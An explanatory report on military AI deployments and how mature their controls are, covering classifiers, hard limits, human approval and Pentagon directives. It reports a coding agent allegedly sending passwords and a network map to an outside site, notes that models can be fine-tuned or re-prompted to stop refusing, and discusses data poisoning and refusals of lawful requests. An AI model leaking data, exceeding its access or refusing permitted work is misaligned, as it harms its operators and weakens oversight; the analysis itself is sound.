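# Whether AI control mechanisms are mature enough for defence and other high-stakes uses

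## Military AI and the controls placed on it

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that once needed human perception or judgement, such as finding a vehicle in a satellite image, summarising intelligence reports, writing computer code or steering a drone towards a target. A control mechanism, or safeguard, is a technical or procedural means of keeping such a system within set limits or stopping it when it leaves them. A policy statement is a written rule or promise about how people will use the system, and it has no effect unless they comply. Officials and companies often call both "guardrails", which makes it hard to tell from a press release whether the software has changed.

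### Four kinds of military AI

Developers train image recognition software on a large collection of pictures that people have already labelled. The software then labels each object in a new picture, usually with a confidence score. It can miss a missile launcher, which may then fire, or mistake a bus for a launcher, which may lead someone to bomb the bus.

Decision support means AI that proposes or ranks options, such as targets, for a person to decide on. Many newer systems use large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models. Language models typically fail by producing a fluent but false statement, or a summary that omits the one report that contradicts the others. Such an error does far more harm in a target list than on a travel form, and more harm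 in either case if the reader does not check the output.

An agent carries out a task in many steps by using software tools. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that another shortened a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These figures come from the agents' builders. Because an agent acts rather than only producing text, it may mistakenly delete a file or send data to the wrong place before anyone has read its plan. A mistake in an early step also carries into the later ones.

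A fully autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without a further human decision. Narrow versions have existed for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, for example, can fire automatically at missiles approaching a ship. A drone that searches a town for armoured vehicles and attacks what it finds would be a much harder case, because it would have to distinguish those vehicles from the many other things in the town. An error can kill people, and no one checks the weapon's choice of target before it attacks.

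The four kinds overlap. The same image recogniser could be used, with the same error rate, in a tool that suggests targets to an analyst and in a drone that attacks targets. Only what happens after its output would differ, so evidence that the recogniser is good enough for the tool does not show that it is good enough for the drone.

### What the US military has deployed

The GenAI.mil portal gives service members, civilian staff and contractors at the US Department of Defense (which the present administration calls the Department of War) access to commercial language models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the new ChatGPT version supports document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. All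 three models run at Impact Level 5, the Department's rating for cloud services allowed to hold sensitive but unclassified information. This rating concerns data protection and is not evidence that a model's answers are correct.

Use of the GenAI.mil portal has grown quickly. In September 2026 James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of the Department's 3 million personnel had used it and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day". He also said that frontier models would spread to the secret and top-secret networks and to special access programmes, which have even tighter rules (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). The number of agents is less certain. The Department claimed in May that its personnel had deployed "hundreds of thousands", while Harper cites a senior official's figure of 100,000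 from earlier in the year. One official with access to the portal said, "I can't build agents" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Department has not defined the word, but it probably counts simple saved assistants as agents, while the official probably meant programs that can act inside other software, such as an email inbox.

Maven Smart System is older and closer to combat. The Department began Project Maven in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. Google, the first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the software company Palantir took over and turned the project into a command-and-control platform. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, Palantir says in its demonstrations that Maven takes in data from more than 150 sources, including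 satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Image recognition puts yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. The AI Asset Tasking Recommender then proposes a weapons platform and munition for each target. The admiral in charge of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has said that the system can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. That figure does not measure how many of the recommendations are right.

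US forces used Maven in the 2026 war with Iran. Under a memo signed by the deputy secretary of defense in March, the Department planned to make Maven a program of record, with its own protected line in the long-term budget, by 30 September 2026. Tom's Hardware put its active users at more than 20,000 in March. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that by September a Pentagon official gave a figure above 100,000. The Marine Corps opened Maven to all commands, including the reserves, from 1 October. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that until then only certain Marine units had access, and only over the secret network. Maven's uses have also widened, and ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* lists logistics, force readiness and budgeting data among them.

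On 1 May 2026 the Department announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. The final list had eight companies: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement, issued under the name War Department, covers "lawful operational use" at Impact Levels 6 and 7. According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), level 6 is for information classified up to secret and level 7 is for highly restricted data. In a statement quoted in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026), Oracle lists its government cloud as covering levels 2, 4, 5 and 6, then names top-secret and special access environments separately. Level 7 is therefore a looser label than level 6, and seems to be shorthand for anything above secret.

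Anthropic is missing from the list because of a dispute with the Department over contract limits, although its Claude model was already on classified networks inside Maven. By September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models and that all of the Maven work had moved months earlier. New entrants now reach the secret and top-secret networks in under three months, down from 18 months or longer, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*.

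### One request and the controls it meets

In a hypothetical case, an analyst on the secret network asks a language model inside Maven to summarise the last day's reports on a suspected missile site and suggest which aircraft could strike it. The public record describes only parts of the real arrangement, but the types of control are familiar and would apply to the request in roughly the following order.

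The first control is isolation. The secret network (SIPRNet) and the top-secret one (JWICS) are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. This makes it hard for an outsider to reach the model or for the model to send anything out, but it does not address wrong answers that stay inside the network. Isolation can also make oversight harder for the vendor, which cannot monitor the model as it would in its own data centre unless the customer gives the vendor's staff or software access.

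The Department's unclassified network, NIPRNet, connects to the internet. WIRED reported in October 2026 that an Accenture contractor had linked a personal coding agent to a system there for about two months, and that the agent appeared to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. If WIRED's account is right, the agent inherited the contractor's administrative rights, so one person's decision bypassed both the network boundary and the access rules.

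Access permissions determine which data an analyst, and the model working for the analyst, may read. They apply to each file separately, but a language model can combine information from many files. Garrett Lee of Broadcom, which sells security software, describes a hypothetical system that is allowed to read maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans, all properly protected. When someone asks which units will have trouble over the next 60 days, the system's answer lists military weaknesses that no single document contained.

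A smaller model called a classifier may screen the request, labelling it so that the system can block or flag it, and a second classifier may screen the answer. OpenAI calls its combination of models, classifiers and monitoring a safety stack. A classifier can let a forbidden request through or block a legitimate one, and the developer can move a threshold to make one error less common, but this makes the other more common. Military versions may have different settings from public ones, so test results for the public product cannot be assumed to apply to them. The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's agreement for GenAI.mil lifted many of the usual restrictions and kept some safeguards.

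The main model's training is also a control. Developers have people rate sample answers and then adjust the model towards the answers they rated well, which include refusals of some requests. Developers also write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives with every request. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) points out that a user with direct access may change the system prompt or train the model further until it stops refusing. The risk is greater with open models, whose developers release the model's internal numbers for others to run and alter. The agreements with Nvidia and Reflection bring such models to the military, the Greek newspaper ΤΟ ΒΗΜΑ reported in *ΗΠΑ* (2026).

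A hard limit is a rule in ordinary code that applies whatever the model produces. It might block the software from assigning a weapon to any point inside a stored no-strike zone. As Tom's Hardware describes them, Maven's blue outlines are marks on a screen. They are a hard limit only if the software also blocks strikes inside them. Even a perfect rule depends on accurate data. If a clinic moves and nobody updates the map, the rule will not protect its new location.

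A person then accepts or rejects the proposal. Human approval can in principle catch any kind of error, including kinds that no engineer foresaw, but this depends on the person having the time, information and authority to disagree.

The system also logs requests and answers, and software or staff check the logs for problems. Someone must also be able to stop the system, and who that is varies. Louis Mosley, a Palantir vice-president, told Reuters that customers have full operational control of Maven and that neither the company nor the US government can switch it off remotely, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*. Mosley was reassuring European buyers, including NATO, and he has an interest in doing so.

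The contract applies to every request, but it is not part of the system that processes them, so a term such as "lawful operational use" does not by itself change any output. A company can turn a contract term into a control by building a classifier or a hard limit that enforces it. Until then, the term is a policy statement that officials can obey or breach and courts can enforce later.

### Control and oversight

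Manheim and Homewood divide these measures into control and oversight. Control uses technical or operational means before or during operation to prevent failures. Oversight acts afterwards, or at the level of management and policy, to detect failures, correct them or give people reasons to avoid repeating them. The broader term "control mechanism" covers both where they keep a system within its limits. Isolation, permissions, training and hard limits are control, while a review of last month's logs is oversight. Red-teaming, which tests a system by attacking it before release, also counts as oversight, because someone must still add a control to fix any weakness it finds.

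In some cases, whether a human oversees a system or is a control within it depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with a human inspector at the end, which a manager can describe as an automated process under outside oversight or as one system with a human control inside it. Human approval of targets is ambiguous in the same way. Manheim and Homewood ask operators to state which description applies and show that the person can do the job, since a human in the loop may give only "a veneer of human oversight" to a process that is effectively automatic.

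Manheim and Homewood's account of when control is possible matters more for military use than the labels do. Control needs either limits defined in advance or a human able to judge in real time. Engineers can define the limits completely for a fuel injector, which works too fast for any person to watch. Nobody has completely defined them for a general-purpose model in an open-ended setting, and Manheim and Homewood think it unclear whether anyone can control frontier systems robustly. Their paper is a conceptual review with no experiments or measured failure rates, so it supports caution but does not show how often a particular safeguard fails.

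They do suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation as a rough measure when nothing better exists. If a monitoring system covers 90% of an AI system's actions, detects 80% of the failures among them and repairs 90% of those in time, it deals with 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%, of all failures. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how three fairly high rates can still leave about a third of failures not repaired in time.

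Their maturity model, an adaptation of one from Microsoft, grades the team responsible for a system on five levels:

1. The team has not defined the risks, publishes nothing about its controls, and may be giving false assurance.
2. It has a partial list of risks and publicises some safeguards, but these miss key risks.
3. It maps risks and safeguards publicly and correctly, without a process that covers and monitors all the important ones.
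4. It pairs risks with suitable safeguards and publishes both, but only for some phases of the system's life, or without continuous monitoring and planned review.
5. It covers all the appropriate risks it has found, along with those that others have disclosed in similar systems, documents its safeguards before even internal use, and keeps watching for new risks.

The scale suits secret programmes poorly because from level 3 upwards a team must publish its work, which a classified programme usually cannot do, however good its controls are. Elsewhere in the paper, Manheim and Homewood accept external review as an alternative to publication, and reviewers with security clearances could presumably do this. A second limit is that the levels grade how well a team manages its risks, and a well-managed team can still use a classifier that misses one attack in ten.

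### Two meanings of "mature"

Engineers have an older scale for the technology itself. NASA devised technology readiness levels in the 1970s, and the Department of Defense later adopted them to judge whether a technology was ready for a weapons programme. In paraphrase, the nine levels are these:

| Level | What the developers can show |
|---|---|
| 1 | Scientists have observed the basic principles |
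| 2 | Someone has worked out a practical application on paper |
| 3 | Experiments support the critical parts of the idea |
| 4 | The components work together in a laboratory |
| 5 | The components work together in a realistic simulated environment |
| 6 | A prototype works in a realistic simulated environment |
| 7 | A prototype works in the real operating environment |
| 8 | The finished system has passed its tests in its final form |
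| 9 | The finished system has worked on real missions |

Much of the disagreement over military AI comes from people using the word "mature" in different senses. They may mean that a control exists and works in the laboratory, which is near level 4, or that someone has shown it to work for a given use in realistic conditions, which is level 7 or above for that use. Classifiers are mature in the first sense, because companies routinely build and measure them. It takes separate evidence to show whether a given classifier is mature in the second sense for a targeting request on a secret network.

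Readiness levels also assume that the system under test stays the same, but commercial models change often. Michael told reporters that the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week", and the Department replaced Claude throughout Maven within months. Users' experience of how the old model failed is of little use in predicting how the new one will fail. A large number of users shows that people find a tool useful, but not how often its safeguards failed.

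In other fields where errors can kill, engineers can write the limits on automated equipment as numbers and test against them. Makers of infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein, build in ranges for dose and flow. Aviation authorities specify the altitudes, speeds and weather in which crews may use automatic flight guidance. On power grids, relays disconnect a line when the current exceeds a set value. People still monitor all of this equipment, and they sometimes miss an alarm.

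Defence adds an adversary who will look for the inputs on which a control fails and has no reason to report them. Secrecy reduces the number of outsiders who can check a claim or learn from an accident. Manheim and Homewood argue that oversight after the event is limited mainly by whether the harm can be undone. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment it detects late, but nobody can reverse a mistaken lethal strike, so targeting depends mostly on controls that act before the weapon is used.

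## The case for fielding AI now under existing law and testing rules

The Department of Defense accepts that the AI it fields will have faults. It argues that delay also leads to deaths, and that law, weapons testing and the chain of command already limit how its forces may use the software. The department wants the software, so it is not a neutral source, and public evidence supports only some of its claims.

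### The January 2026 strategy memo

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, made this case in an AI strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He describes military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future. Alignment, in the technical sense, means that an AI system pursues the goals its developers and users intend. Hegseth expects to field systems that are not fully aligned, because "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

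Several of his orders bear directly on safeguards. Officials had 180 days, until 8 July, to add "any lawful use" terms to all of the Department's contracts for AI services. These terms let the military use a model for any lawful purpose, even if the vendor's usage policy forbids it. The chief digital and AI office must arrange for the newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and this becomes a primary criterion for choosing future models. Emil Michael's research and engineering office must set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

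The memo also starts seven "pace-setting" projects. One is GenAI.mil, and another, Agent Network, develops agents for work ranging from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Project leaders must report monthly on how fast they deploy and update their systems. Later funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for their missions. These measures do not explicitly include an error rate, although "mission impact" could include one.

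Michael takes the same view. He thinks the Department has historically used too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026). "Speed defines victory in the AI era," he said in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

For autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense relies on *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a directive it first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. Under the directive, a new weapon goes through roughly five steps.

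1. Officials classify the weapon as autonomous, if it can select its own targets, or semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous one engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not, so a drone sent to attack any tank of that model would be autonomous.
2. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and comes with a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
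3. Developers verify that the system meets its specification and validate that the specification fits the real task. The tests must be realistic, include an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. This step applies to semi-autonomous weapons as well.
4. Before fielding, a second senior review takes place, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in place of the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check the test results, the operators' training and the full legal review. They also check that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it misbehaves.
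5. After fielding, the service that owns the weapon monitors it and tests any changes, to make sure that they have not weakened critical safety features. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets, mission or environment requires both senior reviews again.

One of the rules is specific enough for engineers to build as a hard limit and test. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or request the operator's input. Other rules are much looser. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a person approves each strike. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" and bring unintended engagements down to "acceptable levels", but the rules set no number for either. Michael's office oversees the work on minimum thresholds for risk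 and reliability.

The directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", said Michael Horowitz, whose office led the 2023 rewrite (Breaking Defense, 2023). Some weapons do not need the senior reviews but must still be tested, including semi-autonomous weapons and human-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming missiles and other equipment. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary may waive the senior reviews for any weapon, but the waiver does not cover the section on testing.

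The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive by early September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in July. The Department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 version is probably still in force.

### Adversaries will not wait

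The argument from competition is strongest for defence against small drones. A unit without a working defence may lose people every week, and test reports do not include those losses. In a memo he signed on 28 September, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

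On this reasoning, early fielding is right if the system prevents more harm during the months of testing than is later caused by faults that testing would have found. If testing takes six months and the system would save five lives a month, fielding it at once saves 30 lives. Early fielding is still the better choice if testing would have caught a fault that kills ten people, but it is much worse if the fault makes the system shoot down an airliner with 150 people on board. In his sentence about imperfect alignment, Hegseth gives the same answer for every kind of military AI, and his memo estimates neither the harm prevented nor the harm caused.

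The memo also says the United States leads its adversaries, so the race argument depends on whether a few months of testing would lose that lead. The memo gives no reason to think it would, though classified intelligence may. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree with the Department that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal. But they think military competition depends more on how widely a force integrates a technology than on who fields the most advanced version first. Operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then work around it. If so, testing helps in the race. The rapid growth of GenAI.mil and Maven is some evidence against this worry, though people may use a model for drafting without trusting it on targets.

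The Department is also building institutions to spread autonomous weapons widely. Its planned Autonomous Warfare Command would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, and the Department wants it to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports earlier deadlines for robotics careers, for talks with Congress on new legal powers and for choosing a commander.

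The competition argument can also lead to less human control than the Department now promises. In April 2026 the Department revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change, and warned in the new text that faster warfare and adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. An official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible if the official was describing the present and the doctrine a possible future, but in that case the Department expects it may have to give up human approval as a safeguard.

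### Learning by fielding

No test range fully reproduces the smoke, jamming and decoys of a battlefield, and an enemy who changes tactics can make last year's test results useless. Hegseth therefore wants operators to try new systems in the field, report problems within days and receive updates faster than the enemy can adapt.

Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the effort to set up the new command, answered the charge of carelessness in a letter of 19 October. They promised that the Department would use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand and which to cut. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports their statement that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". They are asking for evidence at levels 7 to 9 of the readiness scale rather than a laboratory result. This is a stricter standard than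 a certificate, provided that exercises come before combat.

People learn from a failure only if someone notices it and can trace its cause. The lesson is cheap only if the failure did little harm. Military uses of AI differ greatly on both counts:

| Use | How an error usually comes to light | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting routine letters | The writer or the recipient spots it | A correction |
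| Forecasting demand for spare parts | A shelf is empty some weeks later | Delays and idle aircraft |
| Flying drones in an exercise | Observers and cameras record it | A lost drone, if the range is clear of people |
| Defending a base against drones | A drone gets through, or the weapon hits something else | Possibly deaths, on either side of the error |
| Proposing targets for strikes | Someone investigates the site afterwards, if anyone can reach it | Deaths that nobody can reverse |

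The argument works well for the first three rows, but for the fourth it depends on how often drones attack. It is weakest for target proposals, where errors do serious harm and feedback is poor. Kane and Chaudhry report that US forces used Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. Much could be learned from those targets if investigators later established what stood at each site, but from the air, a strike on a wrongly identified building can look just like a successful one.

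Outsiders also cannot tell how much the Department has learned. The pace-setting projects were due to hold their first demonstrations in July. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Department had missed the deadline and had not commented on the projects' status.

Although it wants speed, the Department has been more careful with software written with AI. An instruction that took effect on 8 September classes AI-generated code as unverified. Developers must put it through the same or similar review and security testing as code written by people, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

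### Law and command as the limit

The Department's third argument is that commanders, rather than vendors, should decide how the military uses AI, because commanders answer to elected officials and must obey the law of war, while a software company answers to its owners. A company that makes artillery shells does not choose the battles in which the army fires them. On this view, a vendor's usage limits give a private company a veto over public decisions. The Department therefore rejected Anthropic's proposed contract terms on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons and insisted on being allowed to use the technology for "all lawful purposes". The dispute is now before the courts.

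This is a strong argument about authority, but it does little to show that the software is under control. Law can deter an officer from deliberately attacking a clinic, but it does not reduce how often a recogniser labels clinics as warehouses, and an officer who obeys every rule may still act on the wrong label. Legal limits, like contract terms, become controls only when someone builds them into the system. Directive 3000.09 requires some of that work but does not ensure that it is done. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) recounts that Congress's watchdog found in October that project teams did not always follow the Department's AI guidelines.

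Tillipman (2026), a scholar of government procurement, points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the government decides what "lawful" means at the moment of use. A vendor that disagrees must usually seek a remedy months or years later, when the operation is over. The Department could fairly reply that this is true of everything it buys, and that Congress, the courts and its own lawyers exist to judge what is lawful. Tillipman accepts that the Constitution and surveillance law bind the government whatever a contract contains. She objects to letting officials and companies settle in private negotiations how those laws apply to new AI capabilities.

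### When refusal is a fault

The Department wants to judge AI as it would a rifle, which is defective if it sometimes will not fire. Directive 3000.09 defines failure to include any inability of a system to perform as intended, and adds that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets". A language model trained for the public might refuse to explain the effects of a nerve agent to a military medic, or to help plan a lawful strike. Under this definition, either refusal would be a failure, and it could lead to deaths on the user's own side.

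Hegseth's memo calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks this wording can reasonably be read to cover a model's built-in safeguards as well as the vendor's contract terms. Some also fear that a vendor could switch off a system during an operation. That risk is a good reason to give the military control of the off switch, but it doesn't justify fielding a system without one.

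The directive itself requires something very like refusal, since a weapon that cannot stay within its limits must stop or ask. The Department's objection is therefore to refusals it did not specify, which is reasonable because a commander cannot plan around a vendor's unpublished rules. The Department could specify them itself. It could assemble several thousand lawful military requests, measure how many a model refuses, and have the vendor retrain it until the rate is acceptable. A second set, of unlawful or plainly mistaken requests, would show how often the model complies when it should not. Removing the safeguard altogether would end refusals of lawful requests, but would leave nothing to reduce compliance with unlawful or mistaken ones. If a tired planner swaps two digits in a set of coordinates, a model that stops to query them catches the error without defying anyone. The Department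 might answer that checking orders is an officer's job, but that works only if the officer has time to do it.

Michael wants vendors to restrict what the public can do with their models. In June he said that AI companies have a responsibility to be careful about the "weaponization potential" of what they release, and he was worried about models such as Anthropic's Mythos that could serve as cyber weapons, according to Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*. This is consistent with his wish for fewer limits on military versions, since the users are different. But asking vendors for these restrictions assumes that their safeguards work well enough to be worth having.

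### Several vendors

Michael says the Department made a mistake by relying on a single model, apart from its quarrel with Anthropic. If that model had fallen behind its rivals, the troops would have been stuck with it. Vincent reports that Michael told reporters in September that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok "way faster" than both. Michael is a party to the dispute, and neither popularity nor speed measures accuracy.

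Having several vendors protects the Department if one withdraws, fails or falls behind. It could also reduce errors if the vendors' models checked one another. If two models each miss one launcher in 20 and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same launcher only once in 400. If they always fail on the same pictures, the second model catches none of the first one's misses. Models trained on similar data probably fall somewhere in between. But Michael described choosing a model to suit the mission, not having two models check the same answer.

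More vendors also mean more testing. If five developers each released four models a year, the Department would have 20 models to evaluate, each within 30 days and for every intended use. Kane and Chaudhry find that the Department has not expanded its evaluation facilities, workforce or legal staff to match the move from one vendor to eight on classified networks. Competition also makes it harder for a vendor to keep its safeguards. According to Tillipman, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff he expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to promise the government whatever it wanted.

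### Relying on tests while waiving them

The Department cites its testing rules as a reason for confidence, but it has also created a board that can waive them. Whether this is consistent depends partly on what Hegseth meant when his memo ordered officials to eliminate "blockers" to a list of things that includes test and evaluation. He could have meant obstacles that delay testing, or tests that delay other work. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him using the same construction and adding, "we are blowing up these barriers". A list of what the Board has waived would settle the question.

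The counter-drone memo is the best evidence for the milder reading. It bars a service from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. It also requires commands to accept one another's test results and allows interim approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk. None of these rules removes the first test, and cutting duplicate reviews is consistent with relying on the remaining ones.

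The 30-day target for new models is harder to defend. When a weapon gets a new model, the directive requires testing and possibly another two senior reviews. The Department could start testing before a model's public release, or keep the model out of weapons while offices use it. The memo provides for neither. It also does not exempt the directive, which is Department policy and not a statute, from the Board's power. Michael's office runs the Board, oversees standards for testing autonomous weapons and has one vote in the first senior review. The second review, in which he has no vote, is a real check on that concentration of power.

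Most of the fast-changing models are not inside weapons. The directive covers weapon systems, including those that cue targets for an operator, but not software that isn't part of a weapon. Maven's language models could be classed either way. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that selects targets and decides when to strike them as a separate weapon system. Unless the revised directive does this, the Department can cite its rules to answer questions about a drone, but will have a weaker answer about the language model that proposed the drone's target.

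## The case that controls are not ready for some military uses

Anthropic accepts most of the military uses of AI that the Department of Defense wants, but in February 2026 it refused to allow fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. It objects to the weapons because it thinks the technology is not ready, and to the surveillance mainly because of its values and gaps in the law. Several independent critics would rule out more uses than Anthropic does.

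### What Anthropic accepts and refuses

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026). He supports using Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning, cyber operations and lawful foreign intelligence. He calls partly autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and thinks fully autonomous ones may also prove critical.

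Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons is about current technology. He says that frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He adds that, without proper oversight, such weapons cannot exercise the judgement of trained troops, and that they need guardrails that "don't exist today". He also says that Anthropic offered to work with the Department on making the models more reliable, and that the Department did not accept.

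The objection to mass domestic surveillance would stand even if Claude never made a mistake. Amodei argues that such surveillance is incompatible with democratic values and that the law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could automatically combine these records into a picture of each person's life, for the whole population, and a more accurate model would do it better. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, also told a court that existing law is inadequate, and warned that such tools could chill speech and make discriminatory profiling easier. Anthropic raised one technical worry, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But the main disagreement is over what the government should be allowed to know, and testing safeguards cannot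 settle that.

The claim about weapons is testable in principle, but Amodei's statement gives no error rate, test result or threshold that a model would have to reach. Anthropic also benefits from a reputation for caution. Still, a company that risks a contract worth up to $200 million by admitting a weakness in its product is more believable than one that praises its product. Amodei had also made the argument in emails to the Department weeks earlier, citing the models' edge cases and failure modes, so he did not invent it for the public.

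His remark about missing guardrails is too broad if it covers every autonomous weapon. The Phalanx gun already operates within narrow limits, and so would any weapon built to comply with the time and area rule in Directive 3000.09. The remark is much more convincing when applied to a general-purpose model searching a town, because nobody has fully defined the limits for that use.

### A limit that existed only in the contract

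The two exceptions that Amodei calls "safeguards" were policy statements. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude: Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, software monitors for harmful activity and sometimes intervenes, and customers agree to a usage policy.

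The military used a separate version called Claude Gov. Its monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Only the usage policy expressly prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The court found that Anthropic could not technically enforce this policy or directly see how the Department used the model. If an officer had connected Claude to a weapon in breach of the terms, Anthropic might never have known.

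Training might have made Claude refuse some of the requests involved. But a model asked to label the vehicles in a picture cannot determine whether a person will check the labels before a missile is launched. Enforcing Anthropic's term would have required a hard limit in the software between the model and the weapon, and the Department and its contractors control that software.

### Critics who would rule out more

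Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. She objects to much of what Anthropic accepts. With Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, she wrote *Mind the Gap* (2024), about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. The paper argues that policymakers have concentrated on whether AI could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and have neglected its present use in surveillance and target selection, where errors already kill people.

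Khlaaf and her colleagues also make a security argument. Commercial models learn from public data, including personal information that developers cannot reliably keep out, and an adversary could use the same models to find and track people. An attacker could also plant harmful material in the public data that a future model will learn from. They conclude that it may be necessary to keep military systems and personal data apart from commercial foundation models altogether, which would end the military business of Anthropic and its rivals.

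Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025) that governments should not let generative AI control or guide any weapon. She says it makes things up too often for work in which errors can kill people. Her proposal would presumably not affect the Phalanx, because it runs on conventional software.

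In its 2021 *ICRC position on autonomous weapon systems*, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, asked states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It argues that a commander who does not know what a weapon will strike cannot judge whether the attack is lawful. The committee would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. It wants states to limit the targets, duration, area and scale of use for all other autonomous weapons, prohibit their use where civilians are present, and require that a person be able to switch them off.

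These positions differ in whether better technology would change them:

| Who objects | What they would rule out | Would a more reliable model change this? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier models in fully autonomous weapons | Yes, with proper oversight |
| Anthropic | Mass domestic surveillance | No |
| Khlaaf and colleagues | Possibly all commercial foundation models in military systems | Only in part, as the security problems would remain |
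| Cummings | Generative AI in control of any weapon | Probably, as her objection is to its errors |
| Red Cross | Autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects | Yes, if users could predict the effects |
| Red Cross | Autonomous weapons that target people | No |

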